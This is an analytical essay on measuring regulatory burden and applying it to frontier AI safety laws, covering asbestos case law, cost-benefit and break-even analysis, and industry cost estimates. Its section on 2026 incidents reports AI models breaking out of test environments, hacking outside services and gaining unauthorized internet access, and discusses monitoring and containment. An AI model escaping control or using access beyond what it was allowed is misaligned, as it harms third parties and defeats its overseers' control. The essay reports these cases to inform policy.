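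Asbestos companies challenged the ban, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that the EPA could use the act to deal with it across many industries. It objected mainly that the agency hadn't properly considered anything milder than a ban.

The EPA had compared a world with no new rules under the act to a world with no asbestos manufacturing. The five versions of the ban it studied differed only in their dates. It rejected labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. The judges said it should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upward, estimating costs and benefits at every step. The agency could ban a product only after showing that nothing milder would reduce the risk to an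 acceptable level.

The judges had a good point that a ban shouldn't be compared only with doing nothing. If a product is dangerous enough, almost any ban looks good by that comparison, even if a label would save nearly as many lives for a tenth of the price. But the act listed seven groups of requirements, and the ban covered brakes, pipes, shingles, gaskets and many other products, so under the judges' approach the EPA might have needed dozens of separate studies before it could ban anything.

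The judges also treated the act's list as a ranking from the most burdensome option to the least. That reading is hard to believe, because the last group includes making a manufacturer replace or buy back its product, which would usually cost much more than the warning labels in the third group.

The "least burdensome" requirement was only one reason for the decision. The EPA had adopted a new method of estimating exposure after its hearings closed, so the companies couldn't comment on it. Almost 80 percent of the expected benefits for gaskets depended on that method. The agency had also refused to assess the risks of substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer.

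Parts of the ban were also very expensive for the number of lives they would save. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $128 million to $227 million and saved about three lives, at a cost of at least $43 million each. The EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, when its calculations stopped. The judges weren't persuaded, and said that unquantified benefits can decide a close case but can't justify a ban regardless of cost.

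Brakes, by contrast, accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths that the ban was supposed to prevent, and the cost per life saved was low. The judges wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold the brake ban if the companies had disputed only those figures. They rejected it because the EPA hadn't studied whether asbestos-free brakes would cause more crashes and hadn't properly ruled out milder options. They conceded that it "may well be true" that workplace controls were insufficient and only a ban would do, but the EPA had to prove this and hadn't.

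Within a week of the decision, environmentalists said it proved the act inadequate for controlling chemicals, according to a trade report cited by Nakayama (1992). They were largely right. Rothschild (2024), writing in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, says that the EPA never again tried to use this power to ban a chemical after 1991, and that people long considered the act a dead letter. The surviving parts of the asbestos ban covered new uses of asbestos and products that were already off the market when the EPA issued the ban.

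Congress removed the phrase "least burdensome" in 2016, with support from both parties. Under the amended act, the EPA first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering cost. If it does, the EPA has to regulate enough to remove that risk, and considers costs and benefits when choosing how. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies still imported.

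The wording alone didn't make this outcome inevitable, since the EPA won a lawsuit over a 1986 law on asbestos in schools that also referred to the "least burdensome methods" of protecting people. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Safe Bldg. Alliance v. EPA* (1988) summarizes the ruling, in which a different appeals court upheld the agency's rules even though they named no single least burdensome response for every asbestos hazard. According to an opinion published by Justia, the law covered more than 30,000 schools in very different conditions, and Congress had not said how specific the EPA should be.

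"Least burdensome" is a fairly clear standard. It forbids rules that a milder option could replace, and most people would agree that a safety agency shouldn't impose them. But in 1991 the EPA had to disprove every milder option before it could act. When evidence is scarce, a regulator in that position will lose many cases in which it is right. If companies instead had to prove that a milder option would work, wasteful rules would survive because nobody outside the agency had the data to challenge them.

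The Fifth Circuit took a better approach to asbestos substitutes in the same opinion. It said that the EPA didn't have to find and test every substitute, but had to respond if a company produced credible evidence that one was dangerous. The judges could have treated milder rules the same way. The EPA would still have had to answer the companies' claim that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from brakes by as much as 90 percent, but it wouldn't have had to study options that nobody had proposed.

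### Cost-benefit analysis

Federal agencies also have to assess most major rules before issuing them. Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993, directs agencies to adopt a rule only if they conclude that its benefits justify its costs. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, agencies need a full analysis for a rule that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or that would materially harm a sector, jobs, public health or certain other interests.

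Circular A-4 contains the budget office's instructions for these analyses. The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate it, and the office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The economist Joseph Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, still thinks the circular needs updating and explains why in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

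Agencies can reach different conclusions about preventing disasters under the two versions, because the versions set different discount rates. The 2003 circular sets annual rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version set 2 percent for most purposes. Avoiding a $100 billion disaster ten years from now is worth $82 billion today at 2 percent, $74 billion at 3 percent and $51 billion at 7 percent. An expensive safety rule could therefore pass at 2 percent and fail at 7 percent.

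Under both versions, an agency must compare its rule with alternatives as well as with doing nothing. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4, Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on the 2003 version, includes steps for working out each alternative's effects, pricing them, evaluating any that have no price, and describing the uncertainty.

The agency must persuade the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget. A company can't sue an agency for breaking the executive order, although a court may criticize a bad analysis when it reviews a rule under some other law. Rules still go through this review. The budget office's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* includes a proposal on fees for foreign students' work training that arrived on August 20, 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*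 reported in July that formerly independent agencies must now also coordinate their rules with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, after the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss their heads at will.

Cost-benefit analysis is an incomplete test for AI laws. The order applies only to federal agencies, so Congress and state legislatures can pass laws without doing the analysis. The administration has also weakened the test by requiring agencies to identify ten rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes this as replacing cost-benefit analysis with a comparison of costs and cost savings.

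A more basic problem is estimating the benefits. Engineers can estimate the benefits of a brake standard by counting crashes before and after it, but nobody can do that for a type of disaster that hasn't happened.

### Break-even analysis for rare disasters

When an agency can't quantify a rule's important benefits, the 2003 circular recommends calculating how large they would have to be to cover the costs, a method called threshold or break-even analysis. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for airport security, because nobody could say how likely a terrorist attack was.

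For a single type of disaster, the calculation is simple. Let *C* be what a rule costs each year, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *d* the amount by which the rule cuts the yearly chance of it. The rule saves *d* × *L* a year on average, so it breaks even when

*d* = *C* / *L*.

Suppose a law's duties cost AI developers a total of $200 million a year. The table shows how much the duties would need to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster for their benefits to equal that cost.

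| Loss from one disaster | Reduction needed in its yearly chance | Same reduction, as disasters prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points | 1 every 5 years |
| $10 billion | 2 percentage points | 1 every 50 years |
| $100 billion | 0.2 percentage points | 1 every 500 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 percentage points | 1 every 5,000 years |

If the worst possible loss is $1 billion, the duties are almost certainly an excessive burden. To be justified, they would have to lower the yearly chance of that loss from, say, 25 percent to 5 percent, and few people think the danger is that high or that paperwork and testing could reduce it that much.

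The answer is much less clear for a $100 billion disaster. To pass, the duties need to lower the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If that chance is 0.1 percent, they fail even if they work perfectly, but if it is 1 percent, they only have to remove a fifth of it. Two people who agree about everything except the chance of a disaster could therefore disagree about whether the law is excessive.

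*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, acknowledges that experts disagree about the probability of severe harms from AI. There is no good way to find out which of them is right.

Waiting for more data won't soon show whether the duties work. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.3 percent without the duties and 0.1 percent with them, and that at this reduction their benefits equal their costs. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is then 97 percent without the duties and 99 percent with them, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence either way.

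Indirect evidence is more useful. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining observed harms with modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons. If a reporting duty is meant to prevent a power outage, an assessor could run exercises to see whether a warning reaches grid operators in time to help. The exercises would roughly show how much of the risk the duty removes, but not how large the risk was to begin with.

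The example leaves out some costs and benefits. If the duties also delayed a model that would have been worth $800 million to its users that year, the total cost would be $1 billion, and the duties would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. But people often pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy fire insurance. A government that felt the same way about a $100 billion disaster might accept the original duties for a reduction of less than 0.2 points. The duties might also prevent smaller accidents. If they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by 5 points, that would be worth $50 million a year, and the lower risk of the larger disaster would have to justify only the remaining $150 million.

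An assessor who uses break-even analysis can also repeat the EPA's mistake of comparing a rule only with having no rule. Suppose $190 million of the $200 million pays for an audit and $10 million pays for a reporting system, but only the reporting system reduces the risk. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.2 points, even though the money spent on the audit is wasted. An assessor should calculate a break-even threshold for each duty, then look for a cheaper way to get the same reduction.

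Even then, the burden of proof may decide the case. Suppose careful estimates of the reduction range from 0.02 to 2 percentage points, and the threshold is 0.2. A regulator that has to prove the duties are worth $200 million will lose, as the EPA did, and so will a company that has to prove they aren't, as the medicine companies did in *Fedesa*. If a legislature writes "least burdensome" or "proportionate" into an AI law, it should also specify who has to prove what, because with evidence this weak that choice will often matter more than the definition.

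## The argument that some rules are part of building AI safely

Some supporters of AI safety rules argue that testing a model and keeping it under control are part of building AI properly, so a law requiring them is no more a burden on AI than a law requiring foundations is a burden on housebuilding. They therefore reject the assumption that judges and agencies make when they weigh a rule's burden against its benefits, which is that the rule takes something away from the activity it governs.

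Some people who are wary of regulation accept part of this. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post, warns that AI rules tend to accumulate, but it also describes a lot of safety work as ordinary engineering that companies might call "product". If a model invents facts or ignores its instructions, its developer wants to fix the problem whether or not a law requires it. But developers who would do this work anyway may not need a rule, so supporters have to justify the rule as well as the practice.

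### Rules that create an activity

The idea that a rule can be part of an activity comes from philosophy. John Rawls illustrated it with baseball in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). *Constitutive rules language ontology* explains that anyone can run across a field and slide into a bag, but nobody can steal a base unless the rules of baseball apply. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best for everyone hasn't understood the game, although he could ask the league to change the rule.

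John Searle called such rules constitutive. In a 1965 passage that Lorini and Żełaniec quote in *Introduction*, he contrasted them with rules that only regulate. The rules of football make it possible to play football, whereas the rules of etiquette regulate relationships that people would have anyway.

By this standard, most AI safety rules aren't constitutive, because a company can train a very capable model without testing it. These rules are more like speed limits than the rules of football, since people would still drive without speed limits.

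Laws that create a legal status are an exception, since nobody can be a "licensed developer" without a law that defines the license. But even a rule that really is constitutive can be a burden. *On the Regulative Functions of Constitutive Rules*, a chapter on Searle's distinction, points out that setting up an official way of doing something makes the other ways less available. If a government certified AI models and hospitals bought only certified ones, a developer without a certificate would lose those sales even though nobody had banned its model.

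### Definition, engineering and trust

People who call safety rules part of building AI may be making a claim about words, about machines or about markets.

One version of the argument is that building AI without testing it is, by definition, not building it safely. An opponent can accept that definition and still want to build AI with less safety than the law demands. A supporter of a useless 40-page form could also define safe building to include filling in the form. Definitions do matter in advertising, because a company that tells customers its model is "safety tested" should have tested it, but that supports a rule against false claims rather than a duty to test.

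The engineering version of the argument is that people can't rely on an AI system that no one can test or contain. Evidence could prove this claim wrong, which makes it more useful than a definition.

The economic version of this argument is that rules create the trust a market needs. A hospital buying an AI system can't see how carefully the developer tested it. If it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it won't pay extra for careful testing, so careful developers lose money and some hospitals buy nothing. A standard that every developer must meet could solve this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) similarly argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets.

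The economic version is plausible, but much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a private certificate might create the same trust more cheaply. There is a hint of evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had delayed training its next model for safety reasons, and its shares rose 5 percent that day, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The shares had traded for less than two weeks and were volatile, so the rise shows at most that investors didn't panic.

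### The engineering argument, step by step

The engineering version needs several steps to reach a conclusion about rules:

1. Developers need systems that they can deploy.
2. To deploy a system, they have to test, contain and monitor it well enough.
3. Competition leads them to do less of this than they should.
4. So a rule that requires these practices is not merely a drag on AI.

Developers want to deploy what they build because a model that nobody uses earns nothing. But "deploy" can mean selling a system or putting it to use safely, and the argument fails if it switches from one meaning to the other. Suppose a coding assistant is excellent at its job but would also help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Customers may still buy it, because they wouldn't bear the hospital's loss. Selling the assistant therefore takes less testing than making it safe for everybody.

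The two meanings have moved closer together because developers now use their best models inside the company before selling them. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about the company. An AI agent (a model that can act on its own, for example by running programs) can do a lot of damage in that position. So a developer has a selfish reason to contain and monitor its agents, even if it doesn't care about hospitals.

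### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence that developers need these practices is an incident in which a developer didn't fully use them. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing models when they broke out of a controlled environment. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

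OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't used them in this test because it had underestimated the system, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

The missing safeguard then delayed OpenAI's own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from scores on its results. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

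In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to attack its defenses and fixed the flaws they found.

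Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic had similar trouble and disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during security tests. Its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

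These incidents are good evidence that containment and monitoring are necessary for AI agents skilled at hacking, but they don't show that every duty in an AI law is. A published safety plan or a whistleblower hotline may be a good idea, but neither company stopped training because it lacked one.

How much containment a developer needs is also a matter of degree. OpenAI resumed training on October 1. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this. The company had evidently decided its defenses were good enough to continue without waiting for an outsider to check the repairs.

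### Why developers might do too little

The third step of the argument is that, without a law, competition could stop developers from installing enough safeguards, even if those safeguards are useful to them.

Suppose two developers each consider delaying a model by six weeks to improve its containment. The delay would cost a developer $40 million and save it $70 million in expected losses from its own accidents. But if only one developer delays, it loses $60 million of business to the other. The table shows how much one developer gains or loses in each case.

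| What the developer does | If its rival delays | If its rival doesn't delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Gains $30 million | Loses $30 million |
| Doesn't delay | Gains $60 million | Breaks even |

Each developer earns more by not delaying, whatever its rival does. So neither delays, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had delayed. In this example, a law that made both delay would leave both richer, even without counting the benefit to the public.

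But the result depends on the law applying to everyone who competes for the business. If a foreign developer could ignore the law and take $60 million from each developer that obeyed it, each of those developers would lose $30 million by complying. The law might still be worthwhile because of the accidents it prevented elsewhere, but the developers would be right to call it a cost.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. He thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore combines his proposals for safety rules with tighter export controls on China, which he says would let American companies develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής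 της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Stopping without an order

The pauses of 2026 are also evidence against the claim about competition, because no law forced the companies to stop. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on November 30 the leaders of both companies pointed to their voluntary pauses while asking for stricter rules. OpenAI has also said it will slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

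Anthropic's delay that month is the best example. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files better and make its behavior more reliable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The delay shows that competition doesn't always prevent this kind of care.

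In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is almost exactly what the claim about competition predicts. If the leading developers are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead to pause. It delayed anyway in November, so a company can still be careful after dropping a pledge, but the decision is left to the company.

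The other pauses are weaker evidence that companies will regulate themselves. OpenAI stopped only after its models had attacked other companies, which doesn't show that it was being careful beforehand. The August measures were also limited. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* described them as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Both companies kept releasing frontier models in the autumn, and Anthropic released two in the month it announced its delay. Google released four between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

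Anthropic plans to test, on its own, a 14-day wait between training a leading model and using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait gives researchers time to study the model first. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait about 60 to 90 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of the extra caution that he thinks is justified but that his company won't adopt by itself. Anthropic may just be starting small, though, since it calls the 14 days a trial.

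Misjudgment, as well as competition, can lead developers to do too little. Pachocki blamed OpenAI's failure to monitor the July test on a mistake about what the system could do, and a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake. The third step of the argument is therefore more convincing if it covers both causes. A rule can help with both, for instance by requiring developers to monitor every test of a powerful agent, including tests they consider harmless.

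### The companies' calls for binding rules

The two companies asked for legislation several times in 2026. In June, Amodei proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which third parties would test frontier models and the government could block unsafe releases. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarizes his essay. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up.

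That month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what an AI system can do. Its request covered testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold in August until smaller experiments gave it more evidence that the model would behave as intended, and it now requires stronger evidence throughout training. This is close to what nuclear engineers call a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI currently judges its own evidence, but a law could require a safety case before training continues, and an outside assessor could then reject a weak one.

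Amodei went furthest in November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He wants developers to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. He would also require them to accept outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Under his proposal, authorities could block training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. According to InfoCom, he argued that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

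These requests fit the example of the two developers, each of which would accept a delay if the law imposed the same delay on its rival. But a company could also make these requests because it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself.

### A useful practice can make a bad rule

Even if developers need monitoring, a legislature can write a bad monitoring law. Suppose it had copied OpenAI's practice into law in June 2026. OpenAI's monitoring then focused on training runs and internal uses of frontier models, which the company considered the highest risk, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. A developer could have complied with that law and still had an incident like the one in July.

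A legislature could instead require a result, for example that a developer quickly detect and stop unauthorized activity, and let engineers choose the method. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up something worrying. But compliance with a rule about results is hard to check before something goes wrong, because finding out whether a company's defenses would work takes a realistic test. An inspector can easily see whether the company has installed a particular tool.

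A monitoring law might also be redundant, adding only paperwork, if every frontier developer already monitors its agents. The best reply is that a company can change a voluntary practice whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pledge. If the paperwork really is light, the law may be worth having in case a developer someday fails to monitor its agents.

Even when a safety measure is necessary, a law can be excessively burdensome if it requires a needlessly expensive version. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). If a developer spent $500 million a year on monitored inference, monitoring at that rate would cost $100 million. If a lighter system caught the same problems for 5 percent, or $25 million, a law that required the more expensive system would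 waste $75 million a year.

Direct spending can also understate the burden of regulation. Strange Loop Canon estimates that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and argues that they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent. The post doesn't measure the slowdown, though waiting for legal approval is a familiar source of delay. It acknowledges that the lawyers may also prevent enough trouble to make the delay worthwhile.

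The burden of a safeguard should be compared with what would happen without it. OpenAI lost weeks of work in August and September because its safeguards weren't good enough, and that lost time should be weighed against the burden of better ones. Some of the paused work was safety research, which the company prioritized when it moved jobs to its more secure systems. A rule that prevented such a pause could speed up AI development, though nobody has shown that any existing law would have prevented this one.

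A critic can't call the same duty both redundant and very expensive, because a law that requires what developers already do adds little to their costs beyond paperwork. OpenAI chose to spend the 20 percent without an order from Congress, so critics shouldn't count that spending as a cost of a future law requiring the same monitoring unless OpenAI would otherwise have stopped.

### Companies that might profit from regulation

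Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. Critics have made this charge about AI rules since at least 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Britain held a summit on AI safety. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* explained their view by comparing AI to hammers. A government could require a license to buy a hammer, or it could let anyone buy one and punish people who commit assault. The critics preferred the second approach and thought that licensing AI would mainly help the biggest companies.

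The hammer analogy works well for small harms but less well for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because punishing the attacker afterwards does little for the victims. This does not resolve the worry about who benefits from the rules.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating frontier developers, which have large legal teams, lets established companies write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy without discussing the officials who could shut it down.

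The framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill limits duties to developers of very large models that also have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up would have no duties until it became very large. It is therefore hard to see the bill as a trap for small companies, although a company about to cross the threshold would face a sudden increase in costs.

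But a company can also capture regulation by getting weak rules that replace stronger ones. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents.

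Developers could even pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Amodei's November principles are stricter on some of these points. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the AI rules. A company that mainly wanted protection from states and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either. But Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence of what it wants, because an essay commits the company to less than a bill would.

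The proposed 60-to-90-day wait is harder to judge because people outside the companies can't easily tell which has the best unreleased model. The wait would hurt the leading company most, since the others could use the time to catch up. Anthropic is therefore asking Congress to slow down Anthropic itself if it is ahead, or a competitor if Google is. Freedom Bunker cites one reaction that took the second view.

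Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the wait is a good rule, just as a brick company's support for fire codes doesn't make wooden houses safe. A legislator could ask whether she would accept the same duty if a group with nothing to sell had proposed it. She could also remove features that raise rivals' costs without reducing the risk, such as a minimum number of compliance staff. If the company that proposed the rule objects to losing those features, that may suggest it wanted them to burden its rivals.

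## What rules cost and whether they slow innovation

For decades, governments have measured what their paperwork requirements cost. Their methods are a sensible starting point for judging whether a rule costs too much, but they miss some of the costs that matter most to a technology company.

### Counting the hours

The US Paperwork Reduction Act defines burden as the "time, effort, or financial resources" that people spend to produce, keep or provide information for a federal agency. That includes reading instructions, installing software, searching files and filling in the form. An agency must estimate this burden before the Office of Management and Budget will approve a new form.

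The definition covers only information. If a federal rule made AI developers report security incidents and guard their model files more closely, the hours spent on the reports would count but the guarding wouldn't, though it might cost far more. Agencies can also leave out work that companies usually do anyway.

European governments often use the standard cost model, which Dutch officials developed in the early 2000s. It multiplies four numbers:

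cost per year = *w* × *h* × *n* × *f*

Here *w* is the hourly cost of staff, *h* is the hours each report takes, *n* is the number of companies and *f* is how many reports each company files a year. Suppose 20 developers each file three incident reports a year, and each report takes 40 hours at $150 an hour. Reporting then costs $360,000 a year. If the developers would have spent 25 of those 40 hours on the incident anyway, the rule adds only 15 hours per report, or $135,000 a year.

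This formula works well for comparing a long form with a short one. But the estimates of hours usually come from interviews with a few companies, and the formula leaves out the sales a company loses while it waits for permission and the products it decides not to build.

### Budgets for regulation

A regulatory budget limits the total cost of an agency's rules. Trump's ten-for-one order of January 2025 required agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one. It also set a regulatory budget by requiring the total cost of that year's new rules, minus the savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero".

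This total leaves out the benefits of rules. Suppose an agency repeals a rule that each year costs companies $25 million and prevents $100 million of damage. The budget would show a saving of $25 million, though the public would be $75 million worse off. If the agency repealed a useless form that cost $10 million, the public would gain, but the budget would show a smaller saving.

The best argument for a regulatory budget is that it gives officials a reason to check their own rules for red tape. They rarely do this otherwise, and a rule can stop working without anyone in the agency noticing. A budget would be safer if an agency could claim a saving only after showing that repealing the rule wouldn't noticeably increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

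### Estimates for AI laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, claims that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. The total in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) consists of $39 billion in savings on government contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

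The estimate of contract savings starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government is likely to spend on consultants, accountants and other professional services over a decade. CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. CCIA assumed that a single set of rules would increase AI use among these contractors by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

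To estimate the tax revenue, CCIA took a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise American economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and multiplied the extra output by 17.3 percent, the share the government usually collects in taxes. But CCIA credited preemption with the whole gain from AI, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force.

The contents of the state laws don't affect the estimate either. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted, but the calculation uses neither number.

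The table shows how much the total changes if preemption increases both gains by the same percentage.

| Assumed effect of preemption | Contract savings | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's version: 20% more AI use by contractors, and all of AI's effect on output | $39 billion | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 20% for both | $39 billion | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| 5% for both | $10 billion | $28 billion | $38 billion |
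| 1% for both | $2 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |

CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 percent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also points out that the savings rest on the group's own assumptions. In another version of the estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at no more than $269 billion, with larger contract savings and much less tax revenue. Neither version subtracts anything for the protection people would lose.

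Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Nobody can check the projection against actual results, because Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it was due to take effect.

ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, cites a more modest figure from an EU-funded study, in which compliance made up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The figure matches a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies, which put compliance at about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to build. The Centre's researchers later explained that the estimate was for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

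The 17 percent figure does not apply to frontier models. A risk assessment for a model that costs $1 billion to train is longer than one for a €170,000 hiring tool, but it won't cost $170 million, which is 17 percent of the training cost.

The European Commission claimed in November 2025 that its digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also covered privacy, cookies and cybersecurity reporting, so the €5 billion is not an estimate of what AI rules cost. The AI part mainly postpones duties for high-risk systems, which saves companies money only until the new deadlines.

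None of these figures measures the cost of frontier developers' duties alone, so the estimate here is rough. Suppose a developer employs 40 people at $400,000 each to comply with a frontier AI law and pays $4 million for an audit, for a total of $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in yearly AI revenue, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's draft federal bill. It is 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget, the bill's alternative threshold. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.2 percent.

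Delay could easily cost more than the staff and the audit. If the smaller company expected a new model to bring in $500 million a year, a one-month delay would postpone about $42 million of revenue, and some customers might meanwhile sign with a rival.

### French firms with 49 employees

To test whether a rule makes companies invent less, the best studies compare similar companies that face different rules. Even an accurate estimate of a rule's cost doesn't measure that effect.

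Under French labor law, many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French firms stop growing just short of 50 employees.

*The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms of that size might differ from others for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when their export markets suddenly grew. Firms usually innovate more when this happens, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They seem to have been reluctant to grow past it and take on the new duties.

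Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 percent to 1.6 percent. The 5.7 percent estimate depends on the model being right, unlike the drop near 50 employees, which is observed directly in the data. The estimate also excludes any benefits to workers from councils and safety committees.

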